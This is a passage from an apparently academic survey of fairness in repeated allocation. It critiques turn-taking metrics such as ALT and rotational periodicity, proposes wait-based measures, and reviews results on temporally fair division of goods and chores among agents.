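Rounds that nobody claims cause a different problem. Suppose A uses a telescope every other night and B never uses it, so it is idle half the time. Each window of two nights has a single arrival, so f/a = 1, and the idle night adds 2 to the sum in CALT. CALT is then 3/2, above its supposed maximum of 1, and AALT is a perfect 1. Only EALT, at 0.25, indicates a problem. This hardly matters in the Honey-Jar Game, where a round normally ends when somebody arrives. For other records, we can divide by n instead of a when a window has fewer than n arrivals, and let idle rounds add nothing to the sum.

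Finally, the ALT scores can miss very unequal totals. With two agents and no ties, they depend only on how often the winner changes. AAAABBBB and ABBBBBBB each have one change of winner, so they have the same three scores, even though A and B win four times each in the first history and A wins only once in the second, against seven wins for B.

### Rotational Periodicity

RP gives each agent a *waiting score* and a *win-count score*. For an agent with k sole wins in T rounds, the waiting periods are the numbers of rounds between consecutive wins, so two wins in a row produce a period of 0. Any rounds before the first win form another waiting period, as do any rounds after the last. An agent that never wins has one waiting period of T rounds.

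Let r be the average length of the agent's waiting periods. Under perfect alternation each one lasts n − 1 rounds, and the agent wins T/n times. The two scores compare the agent with these targets:

waiting score = min(r, n − 1) / max(r, n − 1)

win-count score = 1 − |k − T/n| / (T/n), or 0 if k is at least 2T/n

An agent whose average wait is half the target gets a waiting score of 0.5, and so does one whose average wait is twice the target. RP averages the two scores for each agent and then averages the results over all agents. For the three histories, this gives:

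| History | A's waiting periods | B's waiting periods | Average waits | RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 |
| ABBAABBA | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 1.33 and 0.80 | 0.89 |
| AAAABBBB | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 |

Each agent always has four wins, so every win-count score is 1. In ABBAABBA, waiting scores of 0.75 and 0.80 lower RP to 0.89. In AAAABBBB, each agent has three waits of 0 and one wait of 4. These average 1, the target, so two successive monopolies get the same perfect score as strict alternation.

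### Why RP cannot see the order of wins

In every round, an agent either wins or waits. Its waiting periods therefore always add up to T − k, whatever the order of its wins. There are k − 1 periods between wins and up to two more at the ends of the history, so an agent with at least two wins has an average wait of

- (T − k)/(k − 1) if it wins both the first and the last round
- (T − k)/k if it wins only one of them
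- (T − k)/(k + 1) if it wins neither

The order of wins between the first and last rounds does not affect RP. Of the 70 ways to arrange four wins for A and four for B, the 40 that begin and end with different winners all have an RP of 1.00, and the other 30 all have an RP of 0.89. ABBAABBA is one of those 30 because A wins both the first round and the last. If the same pattern starts one round later, as BBAABBAA, RP rises to 1.00.

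The effect of the ends also disappears in longer histories. If the pattern ABBA continues for 1,000 rounds, RP is 0.999. If A wins the first 500 rounds and B the next 500, RP is exactly 1, even though B waits 500 rounds for its first win. For this history, CALT is 0.25 and AALT is 0.001.

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the waiting score as a measure of rhythm. They also say that an agent meets both of RP's targets only if it alternates perfectly, but AAAABBBB is a counterexample. They cite the 0.89 for ABBAABBA as evidence that the waiting score detects irregular turns, but that figure results from where the history starts and stops. They recognise this kind of end effect in ABCABC, which has an RP of 0.94 despite alternating perfectly, and rightly call it an artefact that fades in long histories. The difference between ABABABAB and ABBAABBA fades in the same way.

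Wireless network researchers already knew about the weakness of averages. A common measure of short-term fairness in these networks counts how many times other stations transmit between two transmissions by a given station. *Channel Cycle Time* (2023) argues that averaging these counts loses too much of the information in their full distribution.

### What the validation of RP tested

The main evidence for RP is its agreement with ALT. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the scores in 30 configurations of the Honey-Jar Game, 20 with learning agents and 10 with random play, in groups of two to ten. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the configurations in the same order. RP's correlation was 0.970 with CALT, 0.996 with EALT and 0.967 with AALT. The correlations stayed at 0.95 or more when they counted ties as wins in either or both parts of RP.

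However, the win-count score alone has the same three correlations. Papadopoulos and colleagues also varied its weight within RP and found that the average correlation was 0.978 for every weight from 35% to 100%. The test therefore gives no evidence that the waiting score adds information about turn order. The researchers acknowledge that the waiting score did not change the ranking, and explain that agents in these experiments often stopped winning altogether, which lowers both parts of RP together. They argue that the two parts capture different information in other cases.

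Their examples produce different numbers, but both numbers follow from how often each agent wins. In one example, a long history with two agents, A wins 90% of the rounds and B wins 10%. The average waits are 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11 for A and 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 for B, which gives each agent a waiting score of 0.11. The win-count score is 0.20 for both. Papadopoulos and colleagues report these figures for a regular schedule, but any other order with the same shares would give almost the same result.

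The high correlation has a simpler explanation. When agents collide more often, they have fewer sole wins, which lowers both RP and the ALT scores. Suppose a fraction s of the rounds in a long history has a sole winner and the agents share those wins equally. RP is then

½ · [s + (n − 1)s/(n − s)].

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos and colleagues derive s for agents that act at random. It is 0.815 for two agents, 0.483 for five and 0.193 for ten. With these values, the formula gives an RP of 0.75, 0.46 and 0.19, close to the measured 0.755, 0.456 and 0.187. In random play, RP therefore measures little more than how often somebody wins alone.

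Papadopoulos and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.94 between RP and CALT after adjusting for the number of agents, so group size alone does not explain the agreement. But this adjustment does not separate the number of sole wins from their order. A better test would hold every agent's win count fixed, rearrange the rounds and check whether RP still followed ALT. The eight-round histories show that RP would not follow ALT in such a test.

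RP's other advantage is speed. In the experiments, it was 6 to 20 times faster to compute than an ALT score. For ten agents and 385,281 rounds, RP took 0.67 seconds and ALT took about 13. In artificial histories with 2,000 agents, RP was about 1,220 times faster. The difference grows with the number of agents because the ALT program examines all n rounds of every window. But consecutive windows differ by only two rounds, so a program could update its counts by removing the oldest round and adding the newest. Its running time would then grow with the number of recorded arrivals, and larger windows would take no longer.

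Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend RP for screening large systems and ALT for diagnosing the problems it finds. RP does detect exclusion and unequal wins. ABBBBBBB has an RP of only 0.20, whereas its ALT scores are the same as those of AAAABBBB. But a table of win counts would show this too, and RP would miss long monopolies that even out by the end. The version of RP for unequal shares has the same limitation. If three laboratories have shares of 3:2:1, RP approaches 1 over many repetitions whether they repeat AAABBC or ABACBA.

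### Measuring the waits themselves

The simplest fix is to report the *longest* wait instead of the average. It is 1 round for ABABABAB, 2 for ABBAABBA and 4 for AAAABBBB. If all n agents win and the history is long enough for each to have several turns, the longest wait is at least n − 1 rounds, so round-robin is again the natural comparison. The longest wait can also distinguish histories with identical ALT scores. The winner changes three times in both AABBAABB and AAABABBB, but the longest wait is 2 in the first and 3 in the second.

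The longest wait is easy to explain to the people affected, but one bad stretch determines it. The recorded figure may also be too low if the record starts or stops during a wait. If B has been waiting for three rounds when the record stops, we know only that its wait lasted at least three rounds.

#### How much the waits vary

Since the number of wins largely fixes the average wait, the information about order is in how far the waits spread around it. Researchers on production planning have a measure of this called *response time variability*. It uses the distance from one win to the next, which is the wait plus one. Corominas, García-Villoria and Pastor (2009), in *The Response Time Variability Problem*, define it for a sequence that repeats in a cycle of T rounds. If agent i wins kᵢ times per cycle, its distances average T/kᵢ, and the measure is

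Σᵢ Σ (distance − T/kᵢ)²,

where the inner sum covers all of agent i's distances, including the one from its last win in a cycle to its first in the next.

In ABBAABBA, the distances between each agent's turns alternate between 3 and 1, with an average of 2. All eight distances differ from the average by 1, so the squared differences add up to a variability of 8. In AAAABBBB, each agent has three distances of 1 and one of 5. The average is again 2, but the squared differences add up to 12 per agent, for a variability of 24. ABABABAB has a variability of 0 because every distance is 2.

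The measure also works for unequal shares. For the laboratories with shares of 3:2:1, AAABBC has a variability of 14 and ABACBA has 2. No order reaches 0, because perfect spacing would need A to win every second round and B every third, and these rounds would sometimes coincide.

Corominas and colleagues mention a broadcaster whose advertisers wanted their commercials spread evenly over the season, and a healthcare facility that had to collect waste from different rooms at regular intervals. Measuring the variability of an existing history is easy, but finding the order with the least variability is NP-hard in general. A fast method exists for two agents. By 2009, exact methods for the general problem could handle sequences of about 40 turns.

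Response time variability takes each agent's number of wins as given, so it does not detect unequal shares. ABBBBBBB has a variability of only 0.86, far less than ABBAABBA, because B's distances are nearly all the same and A has only one. Variability must therefore be reported with the win counts.

Another measure of spread is *burstiness*, which researchers use for irregular events such as earthquakes and phone calls. If the distances between an agent's wins have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its burstiness is

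(σ − μ)/(σ + μ).

The burstiness measure is −1 for perfectly regular events, 0 for events that occur at random in continuous time, and close to 1 for extreme bursts. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, show that a short record cannot reach the upper end of the scale. In Twitter data, for example, the measure had a clear ceiling for users with few tweets.

They propose one correction for the number of events and another that also accounts for the shortest distance between them. If we treat AAAABBBB as a cycle, each agent's burstiness is −0.07 without a correction, 0.11 with the first and 1 with the second. The second gives 1 because no order of four wins in eight rounds is more clustered. In short histories, burstiness therefore depends heavily on the correction, and response time variability is easier to interpret.

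Zero is also the wrong chance level for burstiness when a few agents compete in separate rounds. If a fair coin picks one of two agents each round, the distances between an agent's turns have a long-run mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1.41, so burstiness is −0.17.

#### Time since the last win

An agent's *age* is the number of rounds since its last win, and it can be measured at any point in a history. Age drops to 0 when the agent wins and otherwise rises by 1 each round. Li, Li and Eryilmaz (2014) introduced this measure to their field as *time-since-last-service* in *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Design with Regular Service Guarantees in Wireless Networks*. They had video streaming in mind, because viewers need data at regular intervals.

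A waiting period of L rounds adds 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 to the sum of an agent's ages. Four waits of one round therefore add 4 in total, while one wait of four rounds adds 10. If the agent has the same number of waiting periods in both cases, counting waits of zero rounds, the average wait is the same but the average age is different. When both agents' ages start at 0 and are recorded after every round, the average age over both agents is 0.50 for ABABABAB, 0.69 for ABBAABBA and 1.25 for AAAABBBB.

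In a long history, Li and colleagues prove that

average age = ½ · [(mean of distance²) / (mean distance) − 1].

Because the distances are squared, irregular waits raise the average age even when the number of wins stays the same. With round-robin, every distance is n and the average age is (n − 1)/2. If a lottery picks the winner in every round, the same formula gives an average age of n − 1, twice as high as with round-robin.

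Age can also help decide who goes next. Li and colleagues combine it with the amount of data waiting at each transmitter, so that a link's priority rises the longer it goes without service. When there is one resource and everyone always wants it, giving each turn to the agent with the highest age produces a round-robin order.

*Age Optimal Information Gathering and Dissemination on Graphs* (2019) defines average age and *peak age* for a vehicle that visits several locations to collect data. Peak age is the average of the ages reached just before each visit. In a long history this is the average time between visits, so, like RP's waiting score, peak age does not detect irregular waits, despite its name.

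#### When agents are not always waiting

All these measures assume that agents want every turn. A laboratory that goes ten nights without a telescope may not have been waiting if it had nothing to observe, so the record should count only the rounds in which an agent had an open claim.

Waiting times are not always comparable when demand changes. Suppose five laboratories each request one night on a telescope on Monday, and only one laboratory does so the following week. One of the first five has to wait four nights, while the laboratory in the second week does not wait at all. The variance of all six waits includes this difference between the weeks, which no order of turns could have removed. Raz, Avi-Itzhak and Levy make this objection to using the variance of waiting times to measure fairness in queues in *Locality of reference and the use of Sojourn time variance*.

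The Resource Allocation Queueing Fairness Measure (RAQFM) gives everyone present an equal claim on the service at every moment, and compares what each customer receives with the sum of that customer's claims over time. Each claim is smaller when more people are present, so a wait in a crowded queue counts as less unfair than an equally long wait in a short one.

We can adapt this to repeated turns by treating each turn as a separate customer. While an agent is waiting, its claim grows by 1/m each round, where m is the number of agents that want the resource. When it wins, it receives 1. If two agents always want the resource, a distance of 2 between wins gives the agent exactly what it has claimed, a distance of 1 gives it half a turn too much, and a distance of 5 leaves it 1.5 turns short. The squares of these differences add up to 0, 2 and 6 for the three histories, each a quarter of that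 history's response time variability. This version has the advantage that m can change from round to round.

### Comparing a score with chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues use a *coordination score* to put comparisons with chance on a common scale. If M is the observed score and M₀ is its chance baseline, then

coordination score = (M − M₀) / (1 − M₀).

It is 1 for perfect alternation, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse than chance.

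The result depends on what counts as random behaviour. If a fair coin decides each round between two agents, the winner changes half the time, so the baselines are 0.625 for CALT, 0.75 for EALT and 0.5 for AALT. ABBAABBA then has a coordination score of 0.14 and AAAABBBB has −0.71 with any of the three, because all three ALT scores depend only on how many times the winner changes when there are two agents and no ties.

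Random agents in the Honey-Jar Game score lower because they sometimes tie. At each step, each agent has an even chance of moving forward, and it needs two moves to reach the prize. They tie in 5/27 of rounds, or about 19%. The expected CALT, calculated from the possible windows, is about 0.48, and Papadopoulos and colleagues measured 0.486 in 10,000 rounds. With this baseline, the coordination score for the same history, ABBAABBA, rises from 0.14 to 0.37.

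A positive score can also come from luck. If a fair coin toss decides the winner of each round, eight rounds will contain at least four changes of winner half the time, so the score for ABBAABBA is no evidence that the agents are taking turns. The probability of getting the seven changes in ABABABAB this way is 1 in 128. For longer histories, we can simulate random behaviour many times and count how often it scores at least as high as the real agents.

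Negative scores need particular care, because the lowest possible score depends on the baseline. If M is 0, the coordination score is −M₀/(1 − M₀). For random play in the Honey-Jar Game, this gives:

| Agents | CALT baseline | Lowest score with CALT | RP baseline | Lowest score with RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | −0.95 | 0.755 | −3.08 |
| 3 | 0.359 | −0.56 | 0.633 | −1.72 |
| 5 | 0.243 | −0.32 | 0.456 | −0.84 |
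| 10 | 0.111 | −0.12 | 0.187 | −0.23 |

For ten agents, a CALT coordination score of −0.12 is the worst possible result, even though it is close to zero. Negative scores are not directly comparable across measures or group sizes because the lowest possible score varies with both.

The formula also assumes that higher values are better and that 1 is perfect. For average age, where lower is better, we can use (lottery − observed) / (lottery − round-robin), where each term is an average age.

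### Which measures to report together

No single number here covers unequal totals, collisions, long waits and irregular order. A short report can cover them with:

- every agent's number of wins, including zeros
- the shares of rounds with a sole winner, a collision and no claim
- every agent's longest wait and average age
- AALT, with its chance baseline

The last item is useful mainly when the goal is equal turns in a regular order. AALT complements the other measures better than CALT does, because ties add nothing to its score and the second item already covers collisions. The table shows the results for four histories without ties or idle rounds. Longest wait and average age are for the worse-off agent, and the coordination score uses a fair coin as its baseline.

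| History | Wins of A and B | Longest wait | Average age | AALT | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 4 and 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABBAABBA | 4 and 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| AAAABBBB | 4 and 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| ABBBBBBB | 1 and 7 | 7 | 3.50 | 0.14 | −0.71 |

If agents have unequal shares, AALT and its coordination score do not apply, because they reward equal turns. Lag and response time variability can replace them, since both use each agent's own share as the target.

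## Planning a fair sequence when future items are known

A university department usually knows next year's courses, and a charity may have a delivery schedule for its donations. An allocator who knows the future items can plan the whole sequence before the first round. Fairness at the end is then no harder than in a single division, because the allocator can treat all the items as if they arrived together. The problem is harder when the sequence must also be fair within each round, fair over all the rounds so far at every point, or efficient. Only some of these combinations are always possible, and which ones often depends on whether there are two agents or more.

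### The same items every round

Suppose the same items return in each of k rounds and the n agents' values for them never change. If k is a multiple of n, the totals can always be made envy-free. Igarashi and colleagues prove this by starting from any allocation and rotating the bundles. In each later round, every agent passes its bundle to the next agent, and the last agent passes its bundle to the first. After k rounds, each agent has held each of the n bundles exactly k/n times. All agents have therefore received the same items equally often, so none prefers another's total.

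The proof makes no use of the agents' values, so the allocator does not need to know them. It also works for chores.

If the number of rounds k is not a multiple of the number of agents n, no method can even guarantee proportionality. When two agents share one item over three rounds, one of them gets it at most once, but each agent's fair share is 1.5 rounds. Adding other items does not help if they are worth very little compared with the first.

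Rotation can also be wasteful, because it regularly gives agents items that others value more. Igarashi and colleagues show that when k is a multiple of n, some sequence is both proportional and Pareto-optimal overall. They start from the rotation, which is proportional, and repeatedly make changes that help someone and hurt nobody. Every agent keeps at least its proportional share, and the sequence is Pareto-optimal once no such change remains. Checking every sequence takes far too long when there are many items and rounds, but they also give an integer program that is practical for small numbers of agents and items.

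This argument does not work for envy-freeness, because an improvement for one agent can make another envious. In an example from the same paper, three agents share two items:

| Agent | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Over three rounds, an allocation is envy-free only if each agent gets each item once, which is worth 3 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C. But C values the items equally, so A can trade its first item for C's second. A then has the second item twice, for a total of 4, and C still has 2, but B, with 3, now envies A. So no three-round sequence is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. Igarashi and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of rounds and any group of more than two agents, a pair of chores can cause the same conflict.

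Shortening the sequence solves the problem in this example. With two rounds, C can take the first item both times while A and B take the second item once each. Every agent then has a total of 2, nobody envies anyone, and no trade helps one agent without hurting another.

In general, if the agents' values are rational numbers, the allocator can always choose a number of rounds that allows a sequence that is envy-free and Pareto-optimal overall. If the items are all goods or all chores, every round can also be PROP1. The proof starts with an envy-free and Pareto-optimal division of the items as if they could be cut into pieces. An agent's share of an item then becomes the fraction of rounds in which the agent gets the whole item, so an agent with half of an item gets all of it in half of the rounds. The number of rounds needed depends on the agents' values, so the allocator has to learn the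 values before setting it.

With two agents, proportionality and envy-freeness are the same, so for every even number of rounds there is a sequence that is envy-free and Pareto-optimal overall. With two rounds, each round can also be EF1, but with four or more, it is not always possible to meet all three conditions. Suppose the same two items arrive in each of four rounds, and A values them at 1 and 3 while B values them at 1 and 2. Each agent must get one item per round for every round to be EF1, and must get each item twice for the totals to be envy-free. A then has 8 and B has 6. But if A gave B two copies of the first item for one copy of the second, A would have 9 and B would still have 6, so the sequence is not Pareto-optimal. Over two rounds, A gets only one copy of the first item and cannot offer this trade.

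If the allocator gives up Pareto-optimality, two agents can have envy-free totals and EF1 in each round for any even number of rounds. For goods, the method works as follows:

1. Put the items in a row and find the item at which A changes its mind, so that A prefers the left side if it includes this item and the right side if that does.
2. If B prefers one side even when the other includes this pivotal item, give B that side and A the rest in every round. Neither envies the other.
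3. Otherwise, ask both agents which side they prefer without the pivotal item. If they choose different sides, each keeps its choice in every round and only the pivotal item alternates.
4. If they choose the same side, they take turns between that side and a bundle containing everything else.

Igarashi and colleagues left open whether these two guarantees are also compatible for more than two agents.

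### One item per agent in every round

When the items are shifts or rooms, each agent must often get exactly one per round. Researchers call this *repeated matching*, or *repeated house allocation* when only the agents have preferences. Rotation satisfies this condition, and with n agents and n items, each agent gets every item once every n rounds.

However, rotation can be unfair partway through a cycle. Suppose four students, A, B, C and D, rotate through four rooms, two worth 10 to everyone and two worth nothing. A and B have the good rooms first. If each student then passes their room to the next student, B and C have the good rooms in the second round. After two rounds, B has a total of 20 and D has 0, so D would envy B even if one of B's good rooms were removed. If A instead trades rooms with C, and B with D, everyone has 10 after two rounds.

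Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, prove that when the same n items return for three rounds, some sequence of matchings is EF1 after every round, and they give a fast method for finding one.

The problem is harder when both sides have preferences, as with tutors and students who are paired again each week. Cookson and colleagues describe work by Gollapudi and colleagues, who wanted the totals to be EF1 for both sides after every round. Gollapudi and colleagues' positive results cover only values of 0 or 1, and they left the question open for more general values.

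### Two agents and different items

Suppose that a different item can arrive in each round, and the allocator knows all the items, their order and every agent's values in advance. An allocation is *temporally envy-free up to one item*, or TEF1, if it is EF1 after every round. The removed item can differ between rounds and between pairs of agents. For chores, the agent disregards one of its own chores. Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* that it is enough to prove existence for one arrival per round. If several items arrive together, we can put them in any order, and an allocation that is fair after each item is also fair after the whole batch.

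For two agents, a TEF1 allocation always exists. He and colleagues found a fast method for goods in *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past*, and Elkind and colleagues extended it to chores. The allocator goes through the known sequence on paper, tracking only the items since the last point without envy:

1. Give the next item to the agent who envies the other. If neither does, give it to A.
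2. If both agents now envy each other, swap everything they have received since the last envy-free point.
3. If nobody envies anybody, start counting again from here.

In the table below, an agent's balance is how much it values the items it has received since the last envy-free point, minus how much it values the items the other agent has received since then.

| Item | Value to A | Value to B | First choice | A's balance | B's balance | Final choice |
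|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | A | 4 | −6 | B |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | B | 1 | −4 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | B | −1 | −1 | A |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | A | 5 | −7 | A |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | B | 2 | 1 | B |

After item 3, both balances are negative, so the allocator swaps the first three items. A then has items 2 and 3, B has item 1, and neither envies the other. The allocator restarts the count at item 4 and reaches another envy-free point after item 5. At the end, A values its own items at 10 and B's at 7, while B values its own at 14 and A's at 12.

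Without the swap, item 4 could not be allocated fairly. If A took it, B would value its own bundle at 5 and A's bundle at 6 even without item 4. If B took it, A would value its own bundle at 4 and B's bundle at 5 even without item 4.

The method works because both the first choice and its mirror image are EF1 after every item. In each version, a new item goes to the agent who is behind in that version, so removing the item eliminates any new envy. The allocator can therefore choose either version when the block of items ends.

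The swap is possible only because nobody has received anything yet. When item 1 arrives, the allocator must already know that it should go to B. Suppose item 1 has the same values, 4 and 6, but the next three items are worth 1, 2 and 4 to A and 4, 5 and 5 to B. Item 1 must now go to A. If B gets it, items 2 and 3 must go to A to preserve EF1, and giving item 4 to either agent then violates EF1. The right recipient of the first item therefore depends on items that have not arrived.

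#### Batches of items for two agents

Cookson and colleagues extend the method to days on which several items arrive, so that each day's allocation and the total so far are both EF1. They split each day's items into two bundles that are fair whichever agent gets which, and use the agents' balances to assign the bundles.

The method pairs each agent's two favourite items of the day, then its next two, and so on, and puts the two items in each pair into different bundles. Suppose A ranks four items w, x, y, z and B ranks them w, y, x, z. A's pairs are w with x and y with z, and B's are w with y and x with z. The bundles {w, z} and {x, y} separate all four pairs, so each agent gets one of its two favourites whichever bundle it receives. Such a split always exists, however differently the agents rank the items.

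The daily guarantee is stronger than EF1 because it depends only on the rankings, so it holds for any additive values that fit them. Cookson and colleagues call this stronger guarantee *SD-EF1*, where SD stands for stochastic dominance. No method can guarantee SD-EF1 for all the items allocated so far after every day, even if both agents rank the items identically. Suppose that the first- and fourth-ranked items arrive on day 1, the third on day 2 and the second on day 3. The agents must split the two items on day 1, and the agent without the first-ranked item must get the third on day 2. On day 3, SD-EF1 requires the agents to split the top two items and also the bottom two, but one agent already has both of the bottom two.

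### Three or more agents

He et al. proved with a sequence of 23 items that a TEF1 allocation of goods may not exist for three agents. Elkind et al. explain the sequence in three parts. After the first seven items, agent 3 cannot envy agent 1, and agent 2 cannot envy anyone. The next nine ensure that agent 1 or agent 3 envies agent 2. During the last seven, agent 2 must go without some valuable items, so it comes to envy both of the others while one of them still envies it.

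Every agent is now envied by someone, and the last item is as valuable as any before it. No matter who takes it, the earlier envy remains when it is removed. Removing a different item does not help either, because no other item is worth more. The example extends to any larger number of agents.

Some sequences with three or more agents have a TEF1 allocation, but Elkind and colleagues prove that, for goods, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given sequence has one. In their proof, the sequence starts with items that three agents can share equally only if a logic puzzle has a solution. The next 21 items can be allocated fairly only if the agents begin from an equal split, which the researchers checked with an exhaustive computer search. For chores, they prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given partial TEF1 allocation can be completed.

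There are also several common cases in which TEF1 is always possible and easy to achieve for any number of agents:

- **Two types of item.** A charity might distribute food parcels and clothing parcels, where each agent values all parcels of one type equally. The allocator goes through the agents in order for food and in reverse order for clothing.
- **One price per item.** Each item is worth the same to everyone who wants it and nothing to anyone else. The allocator gives a good to whichever of the interested agents has the least so far, and the result is also Pareto-optimal.
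- **A single peak.** Each agent's values for goods rise up to some point in the sequence and fall after it, like the demand for supplies around a natural disaster. The peak can come at a different time for each agent.

#### The conflict with Pareto-optimality

The earlier example of two laboratories sharing an instrument showed that requiring fairness at every prefix can prevent agents from using the weeks that suit them best. Elkind and colleagues give a similar example with four chores. A's disutility is 1.1 for each of the first two chores and 2 for each of the last two. B's is 2 for each of the first two and 1.1 for each of the last two.

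TEF1 requires the agents to split the first two chores, because otherwise one agent would have done two and the other none. It also requires them to split the last two. If B did both, its chores would cost it 4.2, or 2.2 without the worst one, which is more than the 2 that A's single chore would cost it. Each agent therefore ends with a cost of 3.1, although each would have a cost of only 2.2 if A did the first two chores and B did the last two.

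Deciding whether a sequence has an allocation that is both TEF1 and Pareto-optimal is NP-hard even for two agents. For goods, it is also NP-hard to decide whether any TEF1 allocation achieves the highest possible total value, or the highest possible value for the worst-off agent. An allocator can find a TEF1 allocation for two agents quickly but may have no fast way to find one that is also efficient.

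### Fair on each day and fair overall

With three or more agents, an allocator could require fairness on each day and in the final total instead of at every prefix. Cookson and colleagues prove that there is always an allocation that is SD-EF1 on each day and PROP1 overall. Their method has three steps.

The procedure first sorts each agent's values for a day's items from highest to lowest. It then replaces the real items with imaginary ones that all agents rank the same way. The first imaginary item is worth to each agent what that agent's favourite real item is worth, the second is worth what its second favourite is worth, and so on. Next, the procedure divides the imaginary items into groups of n and uses a known method to find an allocation that is EF1 over all days and gives each agent at most one item from each group. Each day, the agent with the first imaginary item picks a real item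 first, the agent with the second picks next, and so on.

Each pick is worth at least as much to the agent as the imaginary item it replaces. For example, the agent with the fifth imaginary item picks after only four items have been taken, so at least one of its own top five remains. The PROP1 guarantee still holds because the items' total value to each agent is unchanged. EF1 may fail, because an agent might value another's real items more than the imaginary ones they replaced. If all agents actually rank the items identically, each day's allocation and the overall allocation can both be SD-EF1.

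For two days, a much simpler method achieves more. On the first day, the agents pick one item at a time in the order 1, 2, …, n, repeating until no items are left. On the second day, they do the same in reverse order. Elkind and colleagues prove that the result is EF1 on each day and in total. Of any two agents, the one who picks earlier on day 1 does not envy the other's items from that day, and any envy of the other's day 2 items disappears when one of them is removed. The same is true of the other agent with the days exchanged, so removing one item is enough to eliminate each agent's envy over both days. This works even if the two days have different items.

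The method fails when a third day is added. With three agents and one item a day, picking in forward, reverse, then forward order gives agent 1 the first and third items and agent 3 the second. Agent 2 gets nothing, while agent 1 would still have an item if one were removed.

Cookson and colleagues left several questions open about longer sequences with more than two agents:

- Can each day be EF1 while the overall total is also EF1?
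- If the same set of items returns every day, can the total be EF1 after every day?
- Can it be EF1 after every day if all agents rank the items identically?

### Proportionality at every prefix

Elkind and colleagues suggested studying a temporal version of PROP1 (TPROP1) because it is weaker than TEF1. TPROP1 requires every prefix to be PROP1. Chen (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division: Simultaneous Guarantees for Goods and Chores*, proves that TPROP1 is always achievable for any number of agents and gives one fast method for goods and another for chores.

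When one item returns every round and everyone values it equally, TPROP1 ensures that no agent is ever more than one turn behind its share. But it does little to stop an agent from getting far ahead. With ten agents, one could get the item in each of the first ten rounds, and the allocation would still be PROP1 because each of the others would be exactly one turn behind.

Chen's allocation of goods rules this out because it also approximates TEF1. If Aᵢ(t) is agent i's bundle after round t, then for every round and every pair of agents,

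vᵢ(Aᵢ(t)) ≥ α · [vᵢ(Aⱼ(t)) − value to i of the best item in Aⱼ(t)], with α = 1/(n − 1).

For two agents, the method's factor α is 1, which means exact TEF1. The factor falls to 1/2 for three agents and 1/9 for ten. However small the factor, if an agent has nothing it values, no other agent ever has two items that the first agent values. Chen shows that this method cannot guarantee a better factor, but a different method might. The best possible factor for three or more agents is unknown.

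#### How the method for goods works

For each agent, the method keeps a list of n active items, starting with the first n to arrive. It subtracts the smallest value on the list from all n items, which reduces at least one to zero. When a new item arrives, it replaces an item that has reached zero, and the method subtracts the smallest remaining value again. Chen gives an example with three agents, one of whom values five items at 4, 1, 3, 2 and 1:

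| After item | Active items | Amount subtracted from each | Values left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3, 0, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Each subtraction takes the same amount from n items. If an agent owns at least one active item every time, its items are worth at least the sum of these amounts, which is 3 in the example. Let v be the value of the agent's bundle and M the value of the best item outside it. The subtractions have taken at most (n − 1)v from the items outside the bundle. At most n − 1 of those items have any value left, and each has at most M. The value of all items so far is therefore at most

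v + (n − 1)v + (n − 1)M = nv + (n − 1)M.

Dividing by n shows that v + M is at least the agent's proportional share, so the allocation is PROP1.

The allocator must still ensure that every agent always owns an active item. Chen does this by working backwards from the last round, with each agent reserving one item from its own active list. When the process reaches the round in which a reserved item arrives, the agent gets that item and reserves another from its previous list. That list has n items and the other agents have reserved at most n − 1 of them, so at least one is free. Always reserving the free item with the most value left gives the approximation to TEF1. Working backwards requires knowing the whole sequence in advance, as does the swap in the two-agent method.

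#### How the method for chores works

Chen treats each chore as a job whose required work equals the chore's cost to the agent. Whenever n jobs are unfinished, an imaginary worker does the same amount of work on each until at least one is finished. A chore is open from its arrival until its job is finished, and at most n chores are open at once. Working backwards again, the method assigns the chores so that no agent ever has two chores open at the same time, according to that agent's own costs.

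When an agent receives a new chore, all its earlier ones are therefore finished. Whenever the imaginary worker worked on one of those earlier chores, it did the same amount of work on each of n − 1 other jobs, so the agent's earlier chores make up at most 1/n of the total cost so far. Without its latest chore, the agent has at most its proportional share, as TPROP1 requires.

Suppose the agent divides all the chores so far into n bundles, making the heaviest as light as possible. The method also ensures that the agent's total burden, including the latest chore, never exceeds 2 − 1/n times the burden of that heaviest bundle. For two agents the factor is 3/2, and no method can guarantee a smaller one. For example, if three chores have burdens of 1, 1 and 2, the agents have to take one each of the first two. Whoever takes the last then has a total burden of 3, although an even split would give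 each agent 2.

#### Why chores have no approximate version of TEF1

For chores, TEF1 compares an agent's cost, excluding its worst chore, with its cost for another agent's chores. An approximate version allows the first cost to be up to β times the second. Chen proves that with three or more agents, no finite β is achievable for every sequence. Elkind and colleagues had conjectured that exact TEF1 could fail for chores, but they could not adapt the example with 23 goods. A valuable good cannot go to an agent whom others envy, whereas a costly chore cannot go to an agent who envies others, so different allocations are possible.

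Chen's example for three agents has nine chores whose costs are powers of a very large number, so only each chore's exponent, or level, matters. If an agent has two chores at or above some level, every other agent must have at least one chore at or above that level, as measured by the first agent's costs. Otherwise, even after one chore is removed, the first agent's cost is more than β times the other's.

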